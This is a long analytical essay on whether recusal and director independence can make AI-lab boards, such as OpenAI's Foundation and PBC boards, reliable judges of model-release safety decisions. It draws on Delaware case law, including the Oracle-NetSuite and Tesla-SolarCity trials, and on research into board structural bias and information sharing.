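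A smaller stockholder can still ask to inspect the company's records. In 2025 the Delaware General Assembly defined these records to include board and committee minutes, materials given to directors, and directors' independence questionnaires. The request must relate to the person's interest as a stockholder, so someone worried about public safety would need to explain how the danger threatens their investment. Cook criticised the MPower plaintiffs for not requesting records before they sued.

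The Foundation has no stockholders, so enforcement there falls mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They can act for the public without owning shares, but they have many other charities to supervise.

### If nine directors stepped out

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards in October 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the company's first year under its agreement with California, calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest. Delaware law probably would not treat it as one without more evidence. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the state's supreme court held that a person on two boards owes full loyalty to both. But section 144 disqualifies a director only for a material interest or a relationship likely to impair their judgment.

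If the PBC's directors resisted an SSC decision to halt a profitable model, the Foundation would have to decide whether to replace them. The nine directors who serve on both boards would be voting on their own seats, so they would recuse themselves if the Foundation's own policy counted dual service as a conflict. Kolter and Christiano would then make the decision.

Those two could not act as the full board. Under the Delaware Code, a quorum is normally a majority of all the directors, here six of the 11, though bylaws can reduce it to a third, or four. The nine could make a quorum by attending and abstaining, because interested directors count towards it. But a resolution needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, and only two would be voting. It would need six votes if all 11 attended, and three if only four did.

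The Foundation's certificate of incorporation could change this, since a corporation without stock may set a quorum below a third or adopt a different system of management. Section 144 would not solve the problem by itself. It accepts the votes of disinterested directors who are "less than a quorum", but only for protection from conflict claims. It expressly preserves challenges to acts that did not follow the statute's procedures, including the voting rules.

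The board could delegate the decision to a committee. It may give a committee nearly all its powers, which could include replacing the PBC's directors unless the Foundation's own rules prevent it. When most of the board is conflicted, Section 144's protection requires the committee to have at least two disinterested members. On this strict view of dual service, the Foundation has exactly two disinterested directors. It had only Kolter before Christiano joined, so it could not have formed such a committee then.

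The committee could act only if both members took part and agreed. If one were ill, recused or unconvinced, the PBC's directors would keep their seats. The full board would also have to create the committee and decide that its two members were disinterested, so the nine would vote on who should judge them. They could reduce that problem by setting up the committee before any particular model was in dispute.

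## Can a director who stays out of the vote still shape the decision?

A director who stays out of the vote can still shape the decision, mostly before the board meets and in private conversations afterwards. Minutes seldom record this influence, but stockholders who sue may obtain emails, phone logs and sworn testimony that can reveal it. Two Delaware trials examined 2016 deals in which a technology founder owned a large share of both the buyer and the company for sale. Larry Ellison stayed almost entirely out of Oracle's decision, while Elon Musk stayed out of Tesla's votes but was involved in much of the rest of the process.

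### Oracle buys NetSuite

Ellison founded the software company Oracle and later co-founded NetSuite, which sold business software online. The trial judge in *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* found that he owned 28.4% of Oracle and 39.8% of NetSuite (Glasscock, 2023). Because he owned a larger share of NetSuite, the seller, than of Oracle, the buyer, he stood to profit if Oracle overpaid. An extra $100 million on the price would have brought him about $40 million as a NetSuite stockholder and cost him about $28 million as an Oracle stockholder.

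Oracle's managers first proposed the NetSuite purchase to the board at a retreat in January 2016, and Ellison left the room before the discussion. The other directors told Oracle's two chief executives, Safra Catz and Mark Hurd, to find out whether the company was interested but not to discuss price. In March the board handed the matter to a special committee of three directors who had reported no conflicts. The committee could study alternatives, hire its own lawyers and bankers, and reject the purchase.

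Oracle's committee met 15 times over seven months. It first offered $100 a share, and NetSuite asked for $125. The committee raised its offer to $106 and NetSuite came down to $120, but the committee then declined to make another offer. For about two weeks, the deal appeared to be over. After the Brexit vote unsettled the markets, NetSuite lowered its price to $111 without a new bid from Oracle. They settled at $109, a dollar below the most the committee had been willing to pay.

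Glasscock ruled for Ellison, finding that he neither controlled Oracle nor tried to influence the purchase. The committee's hard bargaining supported that finding, since a lower price left Ellison worse off overall. The court therefore deferred to the committee's judgment. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Finds for Oracle Founder and CEO in Post-Trial Decision* (2023) concludes that isolating a powerful stockholder from the board's process can prevent a finding that he controlled it.

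The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in January 2025. The justices declined to reweigh the evidence and noted that the plaintiffs had not argued that the judge's findings on control were clearly wrong (Bardash, 2025, *Oracle-NetSuite Deal Gets OK From Delaware Supreme Court*). The factual findings therefore still rest on one judge's reading of the record.

### Tesla buys SolarCity

A conflict rule that only compared shareholdings would have missed most of Musk's reasons for wanting SolarCity, which installed and financed solar panels, to survive. He chaired its board, two of his cousins had founded it, and he and his rocket company SpaceX were the main buyers of its bonds. His shareholdings alone suggested less of a conflict. The trial judge, Slights (2022), put his stakes at about 22% of Tesla and 21.9% of SolarCity in *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*. If Tesla overpaid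 for SolarCity, his gain as a seller and his loss as a buyer would have roughly cancelled out.

SolarCity was running short of cash when Musk proposed the purchase to Tesla's board in February 2016. The directors declined then and again in March. When he came back at the end of May, they agreed to explore it. They formed no special committee, although several of them had ties to SolarCity or to Musk's other companies. They decided that Musk and Antonio Gracias, who also sat on both boards, should not vote but could join high-level discussions of strategy. Musk's brother Kimbal, a SolarCity stockholder, took part and voted, and the board never discussed whether he should step aside.

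The meeting on 20 June shows how little a missed vote can matter. Tesla's bankers at Evercore suggested offering $25 to $27 a share. Musk had already read drafts of their presentation and the offer letter, and he appears to have proposed a premium that worked out to $28.50 a share. He then left the room, and the remaining directors approved a range of about $26.50 to $28.50, with his apparent figure at the top.

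Robyn Denholm, a director with no financial interest in SolarCity, led Tesla's negotiations to buy the company and spent hundreds of hours on them. The board refused to give SolarCity a short-term loan, even though Musk wanted it and had already told his cousin that Tesla would provide it. When Evercore discovered that SolarCity might soon breach the terms of its bank debt, the directors cut their offer. Because Tesla was paying in its own shares, the final deal's value fell from about $2.6 billion at the announcement to about $2.1 billion at completion. About 85% of the votes cast by Tesla's stockholders were in favour of it.

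Slights assumed, without deciding, that Musk controlled Tesla and that the board was conflicted, so he applied entire fairness, the strictest standard of review. He wrote that Musk was "more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be". Musk still won, chiefly because Tesla had paid a fair price. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously affirmed that result in June 2023, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Decision Rejecting Fiduciary Duty Claims*.

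The loose process was still costly. The other directors had settled before trial for $60 million, which insurance paid. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Chancery Finds Tesla Acquisition SolarCity Fair* quotes Slights as saying that Tesla "likely could have avoided" the litigation by using protections such as a special committee.

Both founders won, so the verdicts alone don't distinguish good recusal from bad. Glasscock could rely on a committee that had made the decision without Ellison, whereas Slights found a flawed process and had to examine the price itself.

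### Deciding what the board gets to decide

Ellison's clearest influence over the NetSuite purchase came a year before he recused himself. In February 2015 he discussed the idea with Hurd, who favoured it, and Catz, who was neutral or slightly against it. Ellison strongly opposed it, and Oracle did not pursue it. In the weeks before the 2016 retreat, he privately told Catz that he would not object this time, and the proposal went to the board.

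Ellison had good business reasons for opposing Oracle's purchase of NetSuite in 2015. NetSuite's shares were expensive, and the deal could have confused customers just as Oracle was launching a similar product. Opposing it also meant passing up a chance to sell his own NetSuite shares at a high price. But the episode shows that a founder can stop a proposal before it reaches a meeting where he would have to recuse himself. At an AI lab, a chief executive with shares could likewise keep a three-month delay off the agenda by telling two colleagues that it was a bad idea.

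The stockholders suing Oracle put more weight on the retreat itself, held at Ellison's property in California. Just before the board discussed NetSuite, Ellison had given the directors a talk on Oracle's move into internet-based software, which was also the main argument for buying NetSuite. The plaintiffs argued that the talk had made the board more receptive to the purchase. Glasscock thought this bordered on "the metaphysical", since directors needed regular updates on the company's central strategy. He was probably right about the talk, but it's hard to see how any recusal rule could remove this kind of influence. Ellison had been recommending the purchase for years to "anyone who would listen", and his colleagues still knew his opinion after he left the room.

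Musk kept pressing for the deal. Tesla's directors had a sound reason to change their minds between March and May, because they had wanted to fix production problems with a new car first and had largely done so. Still, someone who wants a deal can ask again after each refusal and needs to succeed only once. Similarly, a board that delays a model release can expect people to ask for it again every few weeks, each time citing another competitor's launch.

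Musk also appealed to people outside the boardroom. On 20 July 2016, the day after Tesla's other directors learned how serious SolarCity's cash problems were, he published a new "master plan" saying it was time to combine the two companies. The directors could still have refused, but they would have had to contradict their chief executive in public. A lab's chief executive could put a safety committee in the same position by announcing a launch date before it met.

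### Calls between meetings

Twelve days after the retreat at which Ellison recused himself, NetSuite's chairman, Evan Goldberg, phoned him. Goldberg was unhappy about the idea of working for Oracle again. Ellison said he would stay out of NetSuite's decision too, but added that Oracle intended to keep NetSuite's managers and leave Goldberg in charge. Ellison never reported the call to Oracle's board or its special committee.

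The plaintiffs argued that these assurances had weakened Oracle's position, because NetSuite's managers no longer had to fear a hostile bid. Glasscock agreed that Ellison should have disclosed the call but found that it had not corrupted the committee's process. The committee didn't know about the conversation, so its decision not to launch a hostile bid was its own. That reasoning doesn't address NetSuite's side, where Goldberg did know about the conversation and had reported it to the board, which might have bargained harder as a result. The eventual fall from $125 to $109 suggests that any effect was small.

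Part of the trouble was that the recusal rules came late. Ellison recused himself in January, but Oracle's management received the committee's written rules only on 26 May. The rules barred him from discussing the deal with anyone except the committee, and required that employees working on it know he was recused. By June the rules were affecting his social life. Goldberg worried that Ellison was angry with him, partly because Ellison had not invited him to his cherry blossom party, and Catz had to explain that Ellison was not allowed to contact him.

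Slights criticised Tesla's recusal rules as imprecise and loosely enforced. On 15 July Evercore's lead banker, Courtney McBean, learned that SolarCity's own bankers had not known how close it was to breaching its debt terms. She immediately phoned Musk, who told her he was very concerned about the pace of Evercore's checks. Within an hour he had arranged daily calls with her team. Less than 30 minutes into the first call, she emailed her colleagues, "We are running out of time." Denholm, who was supposed to lead the work, testified that she did not know Musk was talking to Evercore privately.

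McBean testified that Musk never asked her to change a valuation, and Slights believed her. He thought the calls were probably meant to keep the work moving. But pressure to move faster may be enough to harm a safety decision. If a chief executive phones the people testing a model every morning to ask when they will finish, the testers may run fewer experiments, even if the executive never asks for a particular result. The board will then receive an honest report based on less testing.

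A conflicted director who stays completely silent can keep useful information from the people making the decision. Ellison and Musk both had such information. Glasscock presumed that Ellison had kept quiet about the Goldberg call because he was recused. Musk knew about SolarCity's cash shortage from his seat on its board and did not tell his fellow directors at Tesla, who learned of it from Evercore. The Oracle rules of May 2016 suggest one solution, since they let Ellison speak to the committee and to nobody else. An AI lab could likewise require a recused executive to tell the safety committee everything they know about a model, preferably in writing, and then stay away while the members decide.

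### Who prepares the numbers?

Oracle's committee had separate advisers but still depended on management for much of its information. Catz, Hurd and their staff chose the assumptions in the financial models, recommended the opening bid of $100 and supplied the calculation behind the $110 ceiling. Catz also failed to tell the committee about several conversations with NetSuite's leaders, including one in which its chief executive hinted at the price he wanted. In a 2019 interview, she described Ellison as the company's leader regardless of official titles and said he could rely on her to make his vision come true.

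The plaintiffs saw Catz as Ellison's agent, but Glasscock judged her by her conduct in the negotiations. She repeatedly pushed for a lower price and advised the committee to walk away when NetSuite asked for $120, which went against Ellison's financial interest. The committee also sent managers out before it deliberated, and its bankers at Moelis questioned the managers' assumptions and ran their own valuations. When Catz cut her forecast for NetSuite in July, committee member Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, asked whether the cut was justified. Catz conceded that the cut was a mistake.

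Moelis stood to earn $1 million if Oracle bought nothing and $17 million if the deal went through. The committee preferred this arrangement because Oracle would pay little if the talks failed, and such fees are common in corporate deals. But separate advisers help most when their income does not depend on the outcome, so the same arrangement would be alarming in a safety review. An outside laboratory hired on those terms would earn 17 times as much if a model was released as it would if the model was held back.

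### Can the committee afford to say no?

Oracle's committee could refuse the purchase, and it used that power when it stopped bidding in June 2016. Its position was fairly comfortable because Oracle would carry on as before unless the committee approved the purchase. A safety committee has the same advantage only if a release needs its approval. If managers can release a model unless the committee objects, a divided or poorly informed committee allows the release by doing nothing. OpenAI's agreement with California gives the SSC "an effective approval right", which appears to put it in the stronger position if staff actually wait for its answer.

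A committee with the formal power to refuse a deal can also give in to a threat. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the telecommunications company Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch Communication Systems and wanted to buy the rest. A committee of independent Lynch directors rejected several offers. Alcatel then made a final offer and told the committee it was ready to take a lower one directly to the stockholders if the committee refused. The committee gave in. The Delaware Supreme Court held that courts must apply the strictest review to a buyout of this kind, even if an independent committee or most of the outside stockholders approve it. Glasscock explains that the justices were concerned stockholders might vote against their own interests for fear of what the controlling stockholder would do to them afterwards.

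Delaware judges have disagreed about whether an unused threat matters. In a 2003 case, *In re Cysive*, the judge held that a powerful stockholder could still be a controller even if he had left the committee alone, because the test was whether he could control the company if he wished. Glasscock accepted that Ellison probably could have swayed the NetSuite decision, but gave more weight to the fact that he had not tried. Glasscock also had evidence that Oracle's directors were willing to oppose Ellison, their founder, since they had once made him fire a senior member of his team over his strong objection.

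The *Cysive* approach seems safer for an AI lab. A director who expects the chief executive to resign in protest, and perhaps take the best researchers along, feels pressure even if no one mentions the possibility. Tesla told its investors that it was "highly dependent" on Musk and that his departure would probably disrupt its operations. A chief executive that important has leverage even without shares, and recusal does not reduce it.

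Directors may not need to pressure negotiators who already want to please them. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), a Tesla stockholder challenged Musk's 2018 pay plan, initially valued at around $56 billion. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that Musk had controlled Tesla, at least for this transaction, so the defendants had to prove the plan was fair, and they failed to do so. According to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the judge described a "distortion field" around Musk that kept the board from bargaining at arm's length.

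The people on Tesla's side did not need instructions from Musk to know what he wanted. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had acknowledged in the SolarCity case that Musk had significantly influenced his career. Slights noted that Ehrenpreis personally owned more than 250,000 shares of SpaceX. Tesla's top lawyer, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had once been Musk's divorce lawyer.

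The trial judge cancelled the pay plan, but the Delaware Supreme Court restored it on 19 December 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that the justices ruled only on the remedy and avoided deciding whether the plan had been fair. O'Connell's *Current Month (December 2025)* (2025) quotes the court as saying that the justices had "varying views" on whether Musk was liable. The finding that Musk controlled the transaction therefore survives, but the higher court has not endorsed it.

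The justices restored Musk's pay because he had already worked for six years under the plan, and cancelling it could not put both sides back where they had started, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* (2025). A lab that releases a dangerous model faces a more serious version of this problem. It can withdraw the model, but it cannot take back what people have already learned from it. Nor can it take back the model's weights (the files needed to run it) if it has published them, so even a court willing to intervene would usually act too late.

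### What these trials can't settle

Nobody can estimate how often recusal works from a handful of lawsuits. Stockholders sue when they suspect that a deal has cost them a lot of money, and many suits are dismissed or settled before a judge hears all the evidence. There is no trial when a recused director follows the rules and nobody complains, or when a chief executive blocks a proposal so early that outsiders never hear of it. The defendants in these cases were also unusually powerful. An ordinary outside director with a few thousand shares could not have arranged daily calls with the company's bankers.

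The cases apply best to contracts between a lab and another company, such as OpenAI's dealings with Helion, a fusion energy company in which Sam Altman has invested. They apply less well to decisions about releasing a model, because the judges were asking whether stockholders had paid too much. Slights wrote that "a patently fair price ultimately carries the day." He could compare what Tesla paid with the market value of SolarCity's shares, its expected income and several professional valuations.

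A release decision has no such price to check. Directors can compare a model's test results with risk thresholds, but the lab wrote those thresholds and often chose the tests. Outsiders therefore must rely more on how the decision was made. By that measure, Oracle's process for buying NetSuite would look fairly good despite the unreported calls. Tesla's process for buying SolarCity would have few strengths beyond Denholm's work and the directors' willingness to refuse Musk's loan and cut the price.

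## Are the directors who remain independent in practice?

The directors who remain are often less independent than they look on paper. In the example of the delayed model, four directors without shares decide after the three shareholders recuse themselves. But the chief executive may have recruited some of those four, and others may be old friends or run companies that buy from the lab. Directors with no money at stake can still favour colleagues because of shared ties, background or gratitude, a tendency called structural bias. Researchers have linked such ties to higher pay for chief executives and weaker oversight of them. Their evidence comes from decisions about pay, dismissals and acquisitions, so applying it to the release of a dangerous model takes some guesswork.

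### Why a seat on the board creates loyalty

Cox and Munsinger (1985) gave an early, detailed account of the problem in *Bias in the Boardroom*, where they tried to explain how directors handle lawsuits against their colleagues. When stockholders sue directors on the company's behalf, the board can ask a special litigation committee of uninvolved directors whether the case should continue. These committees had sided with the accused almost every time. A lawsuit can make a company money as well as cost it money, so a committee thinking only of the company should sometimes have let one go ahead.

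Cox and Munsinger began their explanation with how directors get their seats. Chief executives usually handpicked them, and "the act of selection bonds the selectee to the selector." Their evidence came from workplaces, where employees chosen for company committees became more loyal to the company and more grateful to the superiors who had picked them.

Money seemed to matter less. Only 2% of newly elected directors lived mainly on directors' fees. In one survey, outside directors explaining why they joined a board named the quality of its existing members ten times as often as the pay. They wanted to spend time with people they admired. A hybrid lab can remove shares and large fees from its board and still leave this attraction, which is probably stronger at one of the world's best-known AI companies.

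Cox and Munsinger also drew on research showing that people favour their own group when an outsider threatens it. They were writing about stockholders' lawsuits, but a lab's directors could react the same way to campaigners or regulators who demand a delay. The board might then support the chief executive just when criticism was strongest.

The argument's weakness is that it infers how directors behave from psychological research on other people. The committees' near-perfect record also did not last. In later cases, most claims before such committees ended in settlement, not dismissal. In the suit over Oracle's purchase of NetSuite, a special litigation committee even decided that the stockholder should be able to pursue the case, a decision that Delaware Litigation's *Garner exception to attorney client privilege* describes as rare. Telling a colleague that a model needs three more months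 is also easier than accusing that colleague of breaking the law.

### Martha Stewart's friends and two Stanford professors

Delaware judges accept that friendship can bias a director, but they want specific evidence. In 2002 Monica Beam, a stockholder in Martha Stewart's media company, tried to sue Stewart on the company's behalf over her sale of shares in another firm, ImClone. Beam had not first asked the board to act, which Delaware allows if there is reasonable doubt that a majority of the directors could consider such a request impartially. Two of the six directors, including Stewart, clearly could not, so Beam needed to cast doubt on one more.

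She argued that Darla Moore was too close to Stewart. Moore had attended the same wedding reception, appeared in a magazine article about their friendship, and taken over a mutual friend's seat on the board. Another director, Naomi Seligman, had contacted a publisher at Stewart's request about an unflattering biography.

In *Beam v. Stewart*, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the directors' friendships with Stewart were not enough to cast doubt on their independence. A plaintiff must give reason to think that a director would rather damage their own reputation than lose the friendship (Veasey, 2004). Stewart controlled 94% of the votes and could have removed any of the directors, but that did not change the result.

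Nine months earlier, a lower Delaware court had been much more suspicious of ties that looked weaker. Stockholders accused Larry Ellison and three other Oracle directors of selling shares while they knew the company's sales were disappointing. Oracle asked two newer directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the professors concluded in a 1,110-page report that Oracle should drop the claims.

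Both investigators were Stanford professors, and several of the accused had ties to the university. One was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the investigators. Another had given nearly $600,000 to parts of the university closely affiliated with that same investigator. Ellison had given Stanford millions and had been considering a $170 million scholarship programme. None of this money would have gone to the investigators personally. But Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, thought the risk of bias was too great to ignore and refused to end the case. He did not find that the professors had been biased. The accused directors won the case the following year, so the investigators may well have been right.

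Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from who had to prove what. Beam had to set out facts about the directors' friendships in her complaint, before she had any right to question the directors. She could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing but didn't, and Veasey suggested that this might partly explain why she had so few facts. At Oracle, the committee had to prove its own independence, and the stockholders' lawyers could question its members and obtain documents. That was how they learned the extent of the Stanford ties, much of which the professors had left out of their report.

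OpenAI's directors face even less scrutiny than directors do under the *Beam* test, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) leaves the PBC's board to judge its own members' independence. No opposing lawyer questions the members about their friendships, and the board doesn't have to publish its reasons.

In a later ruling, from 2015, Delaware's supreme court doubted the independence of a director who had been close friends with an interested party for 50 years. It contrasted this with a "thin social-circle friendship", but gave little guidance on how to tell the two apart, according to Faegre Drinker's *Director Independence After Zynga* (2017).

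A year later, the same court considered the board of Zynga, a maker of online games. One director and her husband owned a private aeroplane together with the company's controlling stockholder, and the justices took this as a sign that they were very close. They also doubted the independence of two directors who shared a network of business relationships and venture capital investments with him, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling in Zynga* (2016) explains. The second finding could matter in the AI industry, where the same investors and founders often back one another's companies. Gratitude for a board seat is harder for a stockholder to discover than a co-owned aeroplane, because it leaves no such record. The 2025 changes to Delaware law have also made it harder to challenge the independence of a listed company's directors.

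### Do connected boards go easier on the boss?

In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at large American companies, such as having studied or grown up in the same place. By the usual test, which covers only financial and family ties, 87% of the boards were independent. When they also counted social ties, the figure fell to 62%.

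Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less. They also tied pay more closely to performance, and their chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results. However, two people who attended the same university may never have met. Companies with well-connected boards may also differ in other ways, for example by attracting chief executives who could earn more anywhere.

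Some evidence supports that second possibility. In *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex*, Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2009) found that each extra connection to an executive or director at another company added about $17,000 to a chief executive's pay. The premium was unrelated to several measures of how well the company was governed, which suggests that companies were paying for useful contacts. This might explain some of the higher pay that Hwang and Kim found, but it doesn't explain why connected boards were slower to remove a chief executive after bad results.

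Fracassi and Tate came closer to isolating the effect of the ties in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012). They used a panel of companies from the S&P 1500, an index covering most of the American stock market by value, to examine what happened when directors died or retired. Deaths are more convincing evidence because nobody chooses their timing to suit the company, whereas a director may retire because trouble is coming. They found that ties between directors and the chief executive lowered a company's value, especially where few other checks existed, and that companies with more ties made worse acquisitions. More powerful chief executives were also more likely to get connected directors appointed.

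Coles, Daniel and Naveen used a simpler measure in *Co-opted Boards* (2014), the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. When that share was higher, chief executives earned more and were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. Counting only the independent directors who had joined before the chief executive was a better guide to how closely a board supervised than counting all of them. However, boards tend to keep chief executives who do well, and more directors join the longer a chief executive stays, so some of what looks like loyalty may be a reasonable response to success.

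By this measure, almost the whole OpenAI Foundation board is co-opted, because Adam D'Angelo is the only outside director who joined before Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019. But the measure is based only on when directors joined, not on who chose them. Altman may have had little to do with some of the appointments, and the agreements with California and Delaware created pressure to find at least one director from outside the PBC's board.

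### Does it help to disclose a friendship?

Rose and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of friendship in an experiment with experienced company directors. The directors had to decide how far to cut a company's research spending. Deeper cuts would raise short-term profits and help the chief executive earn a bonus, but might harm the company in the long term. Directors who were told to imagine that the chief executive was a friend approved larger cuts. When the company also disclosed the friendship, they approved even larger cuts.

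Disclosing the friendship may have eased the directors' consciences and made them feel freer to act on it. Experiments with paid advisers have found a similar pattern. This study used an invented company and an imaginary friend, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real boardroom.

The choice they faced is much like a release decision. Cutting research rewards the chief executive quickly, while the harm falls on other people and may appear years later. If the lab's four remaining directors only note a friendship in the minutes, they may make the problem worse. They would do better to let someone else cast the deciding vote.

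### The case for directors who know each other

Ties can also make a board better informed. Adams and Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a chief executive who expects directors to use bad news as a reason to interfere will tell them less, so a friendlier board may learn more and give better advice. This could matter at an AI lab, where an executive with private doubts about a model might confide in an old friend before telling a sceptical stranger. But the friend must then be willing to act on those doubts, and the studies of pay and dismissals give some reason to doubt that they would.

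Directors' ties to one another may affect their independence differently from their ties to the chief executive. The University of South Carolina's *Board Social Capital and CEO Pay* summarises research on S&P 1500 companies, which found that chief executives' pay matched stockholders' returns more closely when independent directors had longer and stronger relationships with fellow board members. One plausible reason is that directors find it easier to oppose a chief executive alongside people they trust, whereas directors who have only just met may each wait for somebody else to object. This is a reason not to fill a safety committee entirely with newcomers, even if they have the fewest conflicts of interest.

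Reputation also gives directors a reason to resist. Veasey doubted that people with successful careers elsewhere would risk their good names to protect a social acquaintance. One of Stewart's directors sat on three other large companies' boards and chaired the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, so a scandal could have harmed him far more than social awkwardness would.

This argument is persuasive when wrongdoing is likely to become public and people will know whom to blame, but less so for a model release. Directors lose nothing if they approve a risky model and nothing happens, but investors and staff may blame them the same week if they delay a safe one. The argument's strength also depends on whose opinion a director values. Someone who works in AI safety may fear approving a dangerous model, while someone from finance may be more afraid of appearing to obstruct growth.

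### Two bank executives join OpenAI's boards

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, mostly in Latin America. Vince runs BNY, an American bank that holds and moves assets for other institutions. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would be valuable "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public.

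Both banks are also OpenAI customers, which the Foundation left out of its announcement. BNY has a multiyear agreement with OpenAI, and 20,000 of its employees were building AI agents by December 2025, according to OpenAI (2025). Nubank used OpenAI's models to build an assistant that handled more than two million customer chats a month, according to OpenAI's profile of the bank. Nubank has offered its Brazilian customers a ChatGPT subscription as a benefit, so it also helps OpenAI find users.

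Not For Private Gain (2026) warned that these relationships "may create conflicts of interest". If OpenAI's board discussed BNY's prices, Vince would have an obvious conflict and should leave the discussion. The effect on a safety decision is much harder to predict. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models may want the next one quickly, and its chief executive may not want to annoy an important supplier. But a bank also has a lot to lose from a model that leaks data or helps fraudsters. BNY has an internal board that reviews AI projects before they are used, and Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so he may be more used to delaying a product than most technology executives.

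A customer's caution has limits, though. A bank would suffer directly if a model made mistakes with payments, but a model that helped someone build a biological weapon would mostly harm other people. BNY also uses models from more than one developer, so a three-month delay at OpenAI would probably be little more than an inconvenience for it.

The size of the contracts would help show whether the ties matter, but the usual test of independence is lenient. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director who works for a customer can count as independent unless the customer's yearly payments exceed $1 million or 2% of the customer's revenue, whichever is greater. A customer with $20 billion in revenue could therefore pay up to $400 million a year without disqualifying its chief executive. OpenAI is not yet listed and may use a stricter test. Not For Private Gain asked it in September 2026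 to name the directors it considers independent and explain how it decides.

The two men also share a professional background with people who have an interest in OpenAI's success. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, and Vélez worked there and at Morgan Stanley earlier in his career. Quartz (2026) reported that the same two banks were leading OpenAI's preparations for a share sale. Goldman has employed a great many people, so on its own this looks like a weak tie, closer to Moore's attendance at a wedding reception than to co-ownership of an aeroplane.

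It is also unclear who first suggested the remaining directors. The Foundation's existing directors, including Altman, have a say in who joins its board. Altman cannot sit on the PBC's nominating committee, but Cox and Munsinger were unimpressed by such committees. The share of the largest American companies that had one rose from 9% in 1976 to 79% in 1982, but members commonly discussed candidates with the chief executive before choosing one. OpenAI could address this concern by disclosing who proposed each new director and whether Altman met the candidates first.

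Choosing experts does not avoid the problem either. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two months after the bankers, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate", and his background makes him more likely than most directors to spot a weak safety test. But he may also know some of the people whose work he has to judge. Few people have tested the most advanced models, and many of them learned to do so at one of the companies that now need independent directors.

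## Can disinterested directors decide well when managers control the information?

Suppose the four directors left to decide on the delayed model own no shares and owe nobody a favour. They still rely on the lab's employees to tell them about the weapons test. The lab's own testers run it, a manager summarises their findings, and the chief executive's staff choose the meeting at which the directors see the summary. The manager might write that the model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon or, just as truthfully, that it beat an internet search on three of eleven laboratory tasks. Directors who read only about the eleven tasks may never think to ask for a delay.

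Recusal can make this worse because it often removes the people who know the most. For example, a chief executive with a large shareholding would leave the room, while outside directors such as bankers and professors would stay. Research on ordinary companies suggests that outside directors usually know a good deal about how the business is doing. But they are much less likely to hear about a particular danger if nobody has to report it to them.

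### Why tell a strict board anything?

Adams and Ferreira built their 2007 model of friendly boards on the fact that a board both advises the chief executive and supervises them. The same information helps with both jobs. The model has four steps:

1. Stockholders choose how independent the board will be. A more independent board supervises harder.
2. The chief executive learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the directors.
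3. The directors give advice, which is better if they know what the chief executive knows.
4. The directors decide how closely to supervise. The harder they supervise, the more likely they are to overrule the chief executive and choose a project themselves. Informed directors supervise harder, because they can expect to choose well.

The chief executive wants good advice but also wants to stay in charge. In simplified form, they will share what they know only if *A* > *B* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀), where *A* is how much they value better advice and *B* is how much they value keeping control. The chance that the board takes over is *p*₁ if it is informed and *p*₀ if it isn't.

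In a hypothetical example, the chief executive gains 2 units from better advice and loses 10 if the board takes over. A friendly board would take over 10% of the time if uninformed and 20% if informed. Speaking openly therefore carries an expected loss of 1, less than the gain of 2, so the chief executive speaks. A strict board would take over 20% of the time if uninformed and 60% if informed. The expected loss from speaking openly is now 4, so the chief executive keeps quiet. The strict board then takes over 20% of the time, as often as the friendly one, but without the information it needs to choose well.

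Making a board more independent therefore helps stockholders until the chief executive stops sharing information with it. Beyond that point, more independence can hurt stockholders, so a board made up entirely of tough outsiders may supervise less effectively than a slightly friendlier one.

A recusal rule could cause the same problem. Once the directors who own shares leave, those who remain are probably the most willing to order a delay. A chief executive who expects this has more reason to keep a doubtful test result from them, or to describe the release as routine so that nobody has to leave.

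The model fits safety decisions only loosely, though. It assumes that the chief executive values the board's advice, but most directors have little to offer on whether an AI system could help someone grow a pathogen. If their advice is worthless, the chief executive gains nothing by confiding even in a friendly board. The model also assumes that the chief executive controls what the directors learn. If the testers brief the directors directly, keeping quiet no longer protects the chief executive, and the argument for a friendly board becomes much weaker.

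Adams and Ferreira thought the trade-off would ease where one board advises and another supervises, as in Germany. OpenAI has two boards, but they share most of their directors, and the SSC's chair may attend the PBC board's meetings. Anything Altman tells the PBC board is therefore likely to reach people who can halt a release. That helps oversight as long as he keeps sharing information with the board.

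### When the law added outsiders

Companies choose their own boards, which makes it hard to measure whether outside directors help. A company in trouble may bring in outsiders, who then look like the cause of it. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided much of this problem by using a change in American rules. Starting in 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees and a majority of independent directors. Many companies already complied, but the others had to add outsiders whether they wanted them or not.

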